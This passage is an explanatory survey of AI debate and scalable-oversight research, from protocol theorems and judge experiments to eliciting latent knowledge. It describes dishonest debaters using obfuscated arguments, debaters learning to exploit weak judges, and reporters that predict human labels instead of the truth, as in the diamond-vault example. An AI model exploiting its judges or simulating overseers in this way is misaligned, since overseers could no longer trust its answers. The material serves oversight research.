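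A constant number of human judgments can also be very large. The protocol sets d to 150 times K and draws 192d² ln 100 samples to settle one dispute. Even with K equal to 1, that is about 20 million human answers. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary. An ordinary poll needs only about 660 people to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 99% confidence, but even that is a lot of people for one disputed step.

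### Why one prover is not enough

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers. His method rewrites the computation as polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a judge who checks a random point will almost certainly catch a false claim anywhere in the computation.

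To rewrite a computation like this, the judge must know the rule behind every step, and nobody has such a rule for human judgment. A false claim about one human answer therefore affects only that answer, and a random check will probably miss it.

Suppose a report has 1,000 paragraphs, and the plan is to ask a person about each one and answer "yes" only if all are accurate. A single prover says "yes", but one paragraph is false. If the judge checks ten paragraphs at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the false one. A second debater who knows which paragraph is false can point the judge to it.

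| Situation | Paragraphs the judge checks for a 99% chance of catching a false "yes" |
|---|---|
| One prover, one false paragraph | 990 |
| One prover, 50 false paragraphs | About 90 |
| Two debaters, one false paragraph | 1 |

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with a black box. This is because, as in the first row, the judge has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

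The second row shows one way around this. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. A prover who wants to change the result must then lie about many answers, and the judge can catch her with random checks. The prover must first send a kind of digital fingerprint of all her answers, so that she can't change them once she learns which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers means little. Designers can also create it by asking several people the same question.

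The other exception is for black boxes whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which the judge needs to query only once. Designers can convert any database into this form. But the judge queries a random point, which usually doesn't correspond to a real question, so this works better for a database than for a person.

These results leave a narrower case for a second debater. The dam question is not robust, because one gap in the rainfall records decides it, and Bob is most useful on such questions. But noise weakens his advantage. If people call each of the 1,000 paragraphs accurate with 99.9% probability instead of 100%, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 37%. K is then close to 1,000, so K² is about a million and the theorem on noisy answers no longer guarantees any saving.

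Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The theorems guarantee that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the debate a judge has to read, whereas Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count questions to humans. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits of the question and transcript that a judge can inspect and still reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The judge can use each bit to decide which one to read next, and the transcript can be any length.

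For a computation made of simple logic gates, they prove an upper bound of

log₂(number of gates) + 3.

Suppose the computation has a billion gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. Since a billion is about 2³⁰, the address takes 30 bits. The judge reads the address and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, 33 bits in all. Alice loses if, for example, the gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but she wrote 1 for inputs of 1 and 0.

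A judge can't do much better than this. If she makes 19 readings and uses each result to choose where to look next, there are fewer than 2¹⁹ bits, or about half a million, that she could end up reading. So she needs at least 20 readings if the answer can depend on any of a million bits. Randomizing where she looks reduces this by at most about three readings.

The main theorem is that a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in this class. They start with the 2018 debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time program, and have Alice write out the judge's computation, so that the judge only has to check the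 one gate that Bob names.

The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is the minimum for such a question, but the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it, and that constant matters in practice. If the judge's program had n³ gates for an n-bit question, the upper bound for a million bits would be 63 queries. That is still small, and nobody can currently prove that any problem with easily checked solutions needs much more than the minimum. Proving that one of them needs log₂ n + 6 queries would also show that it needs at least 8n gates, beating the best known lower bound of about 5n.

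None of these bits is a human judgment in the ordinary sense. Someone can check a logic gate without knowing any hydrology, but would need to know some to decide whether page 141 makes up for the missing records. The debaters in these proofs also have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how many queries debate needs if that power is limited or if some queries are about human values.

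### The human model moves into the debaters

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks a person about one step, but Alice has to predict the human answer at every step that needs one, and Bob has to check her predictions. If the 10,000-step plan consists entirely of questions for people, the two debaters together make as many as 20,000 predictions for each answer from a real person. The designers don't have to build a separate predictor like H′, but the system still needs a human model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the debaters, which are trained to win, to supply it from what they learned about people before and during debate training.

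The model also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose Bob predicts each human answer correctly 99% of the time, and Alice has lied about one of the 10,000 answers. About 100 of her honest entries will look wrong to him, along with the lie. If he is no surer about one of these than another, his chance of picking the lie is about 1%. The theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters the same access to human answers that the judge has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much, and ask whether debate would still work if the debaters' predictions were only approximately correct.

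A real person can correct the debaters only where they disagree with each other. If both wrongly expect a hydrologist to accept the correction on page 141, Bob has no reason to challenge it, so nobody asks the hydrologist. After training, Alice and Bob still debate, but no one consults a human, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

Debate can reach conclusions that would take a person more than one sitting to work out carefully. Suppose the official would need to make 10,000 small judgments, each taking a few minutes, to reach her considered judgment about the dam. With debate, she could need to make only one of them for the same conclusion to be reached. This requires the debaters to write down her whole chain of reasoning in steps that make sense on their own. If she would change her mind only after living with a question for a month, there may be no such steps.

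This saving applies to each debate separately, so training on a million debates would probably still require a learned judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate saves work because Alice doesn't have to write out her whole argument. She breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob picks one for her to defend in more detail. But Bob has to know which one to pick. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could exploit this with obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes these as long, complicated chains of argument that the honest debater can't rebut simply and concisely. Such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

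For example, let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but neither knows which. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on.

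If only one range is false at each level, Bob has a one in a million chance of choosing correctly at all six levels. It would take about a million training debates for Bob to catch Alice once, and until then she would keep winning and learn to argue this way.

The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because a debater with unlimited computing power can find the factors. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out the full argument. She would have to list every possible factor and show that it fails, which is impossible for a number this large. But this requirement also makes honest arguments take more work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model defending its code would have to document every part well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

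### Estimating how likely each claim is

Their alternative keeps the short debates of the recursive version but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also gives a probability for each one.
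3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that is small enough for human judgment to settle.

Alice earns a reward if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. The protocol checks his probability against the human judgment at the last level, and against his own new estimates at earlier levels. Bob therefore can't call the report sound and then estimate that one of its essential steps is probably wrong.

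In the prime example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and agrees with his earlier statement that x is not prime. Suppose Alice can't find the false claim either, so she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If the next check used the true answer, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average gain of zero.

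Honest provers have the opposite problem. If x really is prime, a dishonest Bob can give exactly the same estimates. Each is wrong by only 0.1, and after six levels his error may be as small as a millionth. Alice's correct argument then looks almost the same as an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such arguments with a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, however the errors are related. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

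In one of their examples, the question is whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 400 out of 600 do. To remove the majority, Bob has to claim that 100 of those 400 are wrong, which gives each a 25% chance of error on average. So ρ is 4, and an honest Alice can pick a study where Bob's estimate is off by at least 0.25. In the prime example, one false range out of ten is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10, the maximum for an argument with ten subclaims per level.

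Stability matters only for honest provers. An honest Bob can counter a false argument whether or not it is stable, using only moderately more computation than Alice. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which makes the system less useful but doesn't reward lying. An honest prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims in its argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software that checks formal proofs for mathematical claims, whose proofs often depend on every step, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

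The condition above comes from the corrected version of the paper, dated July 2026, which defines stability using each subclaim's overall probability. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

Stable arguments should make training much faster. With ten subclaims per level, six levels and a ρ of 4, Alice would need on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates to receive a useful signal, compared with a million when Bob has to guess. But the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per level, and for ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. Alice therefore could not present the 600 drug studies at a single level, and grouping them might make her argument less stable. Bob might need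 much less computation than this upper bound, but the bound supports the phrase "moderately more computation" only when q is small.

The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers almost all questions correctly, but the judge can still reward the wrong debater on a particular question. At the last level, Bob's probability is a forecast of a human judgment, so the estimator needs a human model too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors for future work. If most people would accept the snowmelt correction on page 141 as a substitute for the missing rainfall records, Bob does best by predicting that they will.

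## How well learned judges stand in for human judges

A model that predicts people's verdicts does well even when it repeats their mistakes. Designers who replace the human judge with such a model have to decide whether to judge it against the right answer or the answer a human judge would have reached.

Suppose a human and a model judge the same 100 debates, and each gets 80 right. They agree on all 100 if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if their mistakes never overlap. Most experiments measure only accuracy, because it is easy to score on a dataset with known answers. Measuring agreement requires human verdicts on the same debates.

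### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. Because careful judgments take a lot of time, they combined a few of them with many quick guesses. The research organization Ought, which ran the project with Oxford University, compares this to the early rounds of distillation, when the amplified team is still weak.

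Participants worked on two kinds of question. For Fermi estimates, they decided, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. For political claims, they searched the web to decide whether a statement was true, and the researchers scored their answers against professional fact-checkers' verdicts.

In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans reports a pilot in which 250 paid participants per task answered each question several times, with more time at each stage. Accuracy on the Fermi estimates rose from 59% with a five-second limit to 79% with 320 seconds. On the political claims, it rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at nine minutes, and even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

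The main study collected about 26,500 judgments from more than 800 people and tested whether algorithms could predict individuals' slow judgments. The team tried collaborative filtering, the method that recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes, but it did not help. Slow judgments were only a little more accurate than quick ones, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The median participant had answered only five questions, which provided very little evidence of that person's habits.

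Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test, so the failure is weak evidence about whether careful judgment can be predicted. Even the longest time limit was about eight minutes in total, far less than the few days in Christiano's definition of considered judgment.

### Predicting one person with a language model

Later researchers gave the prediction task to language models. A digital twin is a model that receives one person's past answers and predicts how that person would answer new questions, which makes it an explicit human model. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 Americans. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) explains that participants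 later repeated the test tasks, so researchers can compare the twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the measure that researchers use for this comparison:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating her own answers.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that the standard twins reach an average accuracy of 71.7%. This is 87.7% of the accuracy people reach when they are retested, so people reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. Earlier, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 people, and these agents reached 86% of the participants' own consistency.

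These ratios can make a twin look better than it is. They can exceed 100%. Suppose the official answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time. Two of her answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but a predictor that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time and scores about 110%. A predictor can also score well without any information about her. If 70% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that predicts this answer for everyone is right 70% of the time.

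Wang and colleagues found that the second problem is common. They reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with twins, and the twins could reproduce average human effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. They point out that shuffling the predicted answers among participants would not change the average. They then tried a more favorable case, a study of how political partisans think the other side sees them, where a person's party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers needed.

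*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar result for personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions stayed close to typical human scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

How much this matters for a learned judge depends on whose judgment it replaces. If the designers want a typical person's verdict, good averages may be enough, and a small sample of human verdicts can correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. But that correction can't add missing information about a particular official if the designers want her verdict. The twins also predicted answers to surveys and short experiments, which are closer to first reactions than to conclusions after a long debate.

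### Debate against two simpler methods

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides the main early baseline for debates with model judges. The experiments used nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

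In the main version of consultancy, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the consultant would be right only 50% of the time, so this version is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Debate beat it on every type of task.

Debate improved on direct answering less consistently. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

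Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how training would work. On the same kind of text question, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would look accurate but approve every mistake. Judges noticed the AI's mistakes much more often in debate than in consultancy, but debate made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

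Kenton and colleagues used no human judges in their study. They suspected that models are poorly prepared to judge debates because their training favors answering questions directly, and they suggested comparing the models with people.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judges that can see everything the debaters see. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This baseline is fairer than one that forces the proposer to argue for falsehoods, because the proposer always defends its own answer.

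The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all of which a computer can mark. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, describes the same study and adds mathematics problems. The table treats the two accounts as one experiment.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". F1 for each verdict is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 60% of solutions are correct and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because it never catches a mistake.

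| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 |
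| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 15.5 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 6.4 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 3.4 |

In the May paper, which covers code and logic, debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairings, with 95% confidence intervals for the gains starting at 6 points or higher. The other two pairings, both on code, showed no clear difference. Their intervals run from about −3 to +4 points, so a small effect remains possible.

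In mathematics, with gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The smallest judge did worse with debate than with the solution alone. In both cases, much of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy arose because consultancy's one-sided defense made the judge do worse.

Elasky and colleagues explain the results for code and logic with two conditions. The critic must be better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is without help, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge. In the correct verdicts the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. For the three successful pairings, the figure was at least 88% in both formats.

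A judge could still be accepting the critic's view too easily. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judge did when a wrong critic misled it. In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on code was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard problems, which would account for some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping the verdicts of a better classifier.

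Other tests fit that suspicion. When the team removed the two rounds of argument and kept only the critic's opening statement, the successful judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Giving the Qwen judge two independent consultants instead of one did not significantly improve its scores on code. Replacing that judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B improved consultancy so much that debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the lead to 7.3 points.

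A reader of the forum post objected that macro-F1 favors judges who give balanced verdicts. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explains only about one point of Qwen's 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy still rose by about 11 points for both logic pairings and by 7.6 for Qwen on code. The same reader called the method a "scaffolded grader" because the critic is free to agree, which seems right to me. The experiment shows that a good second opinion helps, but it does not test a debater assigned to defend a false answer.

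### Why the type of error matters

The gains came mainly from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings of the May paper, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for good ones. When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

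Two judges can therefore have the same accuracy and very different effects on training. Suppose 1,000 solutions include 700 correct and 300 wrong ones.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 665 | 595 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 120 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Share of rewards that go to wrong solutions | 15.3% | 7.8% |

The share of rewards that goes to mistakes is about twice as large with the lenient judge. Training would probably widen the difference, since a model that learns which mistakes the judge rewards can make them more often.

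None of the experiments described so far trained the debaters against the judge. Two projects from 2026 did, with differing results. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. A team led by Kenton found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge.

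### How a fact check can mislead

A small experiment from 2026 found that letting a judge look up a few facts to verify claims can make its judgments worse. An honest and a dishonest debater, both played by Llama 3.3 70B, argued about 106 questions on three invented worlds. The debaters could read the description of each world. The judge could not, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular claim.

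| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B: dishonest wins | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B: dishonest wins | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that test covered only 39 debates. With a few checks, both judges did worse than with none. The smaller one often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on everything else. The larger one was more often misled by a wrong reply about an honest claim. In one case, it asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether there had been a dispute, and the answering model replied "no" instead of "not addressed".

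The official could be misled in the same way if she checked only that page 141 contains a correction, and not what the correction covers. In the theorems on debate, the judge checks the disputed step, but the experiment let the judge choose what to check, and a weak judge chose badly.

The judge in the first column had no information about the invented worlds but was still right 98% of the time, which also raises doubts about the setup. The honest answers were probably recognizable from how they were written, so almost any extra information could only lower the judge's accuracy. The result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how common the problem would be in realistic debates or whether people would make the same mistakes.

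### People and models judging the same claims

The most direct comparison is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were eight AI models and people without expertise in the subjects. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

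The 507 participants were divided among five conditions. About half began with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Among those who saw a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy with an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Most models started out far more accurate than the people, probably because they had seen the facts in training. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief.

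| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The only statistically significant changes for models in this table are gains by GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. The three small open models all became less accurate without an assigned belief, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate did help some models in some conditions.

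The human judges' gain in accuracy is also less certain than the title suggests. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of about 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Because the group happened to start below 50%, people who guessed again would also have improved on average. After hearing the AI systems, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance between groups this small.

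A replacement judge's final accuracy matters more than how much its accuracy changed during debate. Without an assigned belief, all five models in the table ended up at least 20 points more accurate than people. On questions like these, a designer who only wants correct verdicts should choose a model, even though it learned little from the debate.

A designer who wants human verdicts should not use GPT-5.2 in place of these people, because it would predict their verdicts poorly despite being more accurate. People judged 57.6% of the debates correctly, and GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% correctly. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. On the same debates, they could therefore agree at most 67% of the time, and they would agree about 56% of the time if their errors were independent.

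Assigning beliefs to the models brought their accuracy close to the human level, but the models did not react as people did. People who began with a mistaken belief often corrected it, but Claude Sonnet 4, when told to hold a false belief, fell from 13.1% accuracy before the debate to 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same instruction, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Carro and colleagues note that their instructions asked a model both to keep to its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the evidence was strong enough. A model's response may depend on how it resolves this conflict, and a person who is simply mistaken faces no clear equivalent.

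### Errors that judges and debaters share

Shared mistakes weaken the combination of a critic and a judge, just as they weaken a vote among copies. Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 wrong answers, and the critic misses 100 of them. If the judge alone would notice 60% of mistakes, and its misses are unrelated to the critic's, 40 wrong answers get past both. If the judge misses the same 100 answers as the critic, all 100 get past both.

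Models from one family have similar training and may share blind spots. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, every judge came from the same family as its debaters. A reader pointed out that this could also help the judge, since related models might understand each other's arguments better. Elasky and colleagues thought shared mistakes were the more likely effect and planned to test judges and debaters from different families.

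Kenton and colleagues speculated that judges prefer arguments from their own model family, because their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest. Earlier research had found a similar preference in models that grade their own writing. Carro and colleagues' results show no clear pattern. After debates between Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4 judged less accurately, though not significantly so. GPT-5.2 improved and GPT-4o did not. These judges also differ in ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of family.

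Panels of judges give clearer evidence. Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had them discuss each debate before deciding. Discussion did not significantly help either panel, and seven copies did no better than three. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

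Seven judges based on different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they were also given different personal backgrounds, so either difference could explain the gain. Voting worked best for people. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A company that replaced a human panel with copies of one model would save money on each vote but might lose most of the benefit of having several voters.

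### Comparing individual verdicts

Other studies have used both human and model judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped both when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges could be more accurate than people on controversial claims, and that models with assigned personas did best. These comparisons, like those in Carro and colleagues' main results, measure each group's accuracy, not whether people and models agree on individual debates.

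Elasky and colleagues cite a direct measurement of agreement from outside debate, in which Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The models also had systematic biases, such as favoring longer answers and their own writing. Debaters can learn to exploit such biases, so the biases could affect training much more than they affect average agreement.

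A direct test of whether a model can stand in for human judges would have at least two people and the model judge every transcript. If two people agree on 70% of the debates and the model agrees with each of them on 70%, it is as good a substitute as another person by this measure. Researchers would also need to look at the disagreements, because a model that differs from people mainly when a debater is lying could still ruin the training signal. With 400 debates, they could estimate agreement to within about five points. That would take 800 human verdicts, not many more than the 507 that Carro and colleagues analyzed.

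## Honest answers versus predictions of human answers

A model that always agrees with human judges can replace them, but its answers contain nothing they would not have concluded themselves. This is a problem when the model has information they lack. Suppose a company trains an AI system to trade stocks, and it buys shares in a firm because it predicts a merger. If someone asks the system what is about to happen to the firm, the company wants the answer to mention the merger, even though none of its employees could have given that answer.

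Christiano describes the obvious way to train such a system in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Designers choose questions that people can answer reliably and train the system on those answers while it learns its main task. He hopes the system will learn the intended policy and keep reporting what it knows on questions no person could answer, but fears it will learn the instrumental policy, which he defines broadly as saying whatever scores well in training. The simplest way to do that is to predict the labeller's answer. Here, a model knows a fact if it has worked the fact out and uses it to do its task.

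The intended and instrumental policies give the same answer whenever the labeller is right. If she makes random mistakes on 5% of questions, they still agree, because the truth remains the best guess about her label. But if she is wrong every time someone has tampered with a camera, the best prediction of her label in those cases is her mistake. With 100 such cases among 10,000 labels, the intended policy matches 9,900 labels and the instrumental policy matches all of them, so training favors the instrumental policy.

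### A camera that still shows the diamond

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that no person knows how to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

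Some plans lead to a bad outcome but still produce footage that looks good. For example, a thief might fix a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the picture and the tampering somewhere in its computation. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal results to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on footage from a weaker system whose actions people can follow.

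| What happened | What the labeller sees | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief used a picture, which slipped | A crooked picture | "No" | "No" |
| A thief used a perfect picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case separates the policies. Adding it to the training data would make matters worse, since the labeller would write "yes".

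Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that follows the intended policy a direct translator. It translates what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe. It is an explicit human model that nobody designed, and in this case it is the failure. If the system uses a human simulator to check each plan, the plan with the perfect picture passes, and a search through enough plans may well find one like it.

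### Why debate and amplification may not be enough

Amplification and debate should produce better labels, which are the natural remedy. But Christiano and colleagues find cases in which training could produce a human simulator, a model that predicts what a human would answer instead of answering honestly, even if both methods work as intended.

One way to train the reporter is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, does not. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person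 knows.

People could learn about transistors from AI assistants trained by debate or amplification. But training a network to predict footage may take much less compute than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that explains each step to a person. With similar compute, the predictor could then still contain knowledge that the assisted labellers lack, and a reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed labellers. Better labels reduce the number of cases in which the labellers are wrong, but they don't train the reporter to answer honestly in the remaining cases.

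These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible network for which it fails, however unlikely that network is. Debate might still be enough in practice if the assistants can explain nearly everything the predictor uses.

### When each policy is cheaper

If both policies fit the labels, the result depends on which one training finds more easily. The most important factors are how much information it takes to specify the policy and how much computation the policy needs to answer a question.

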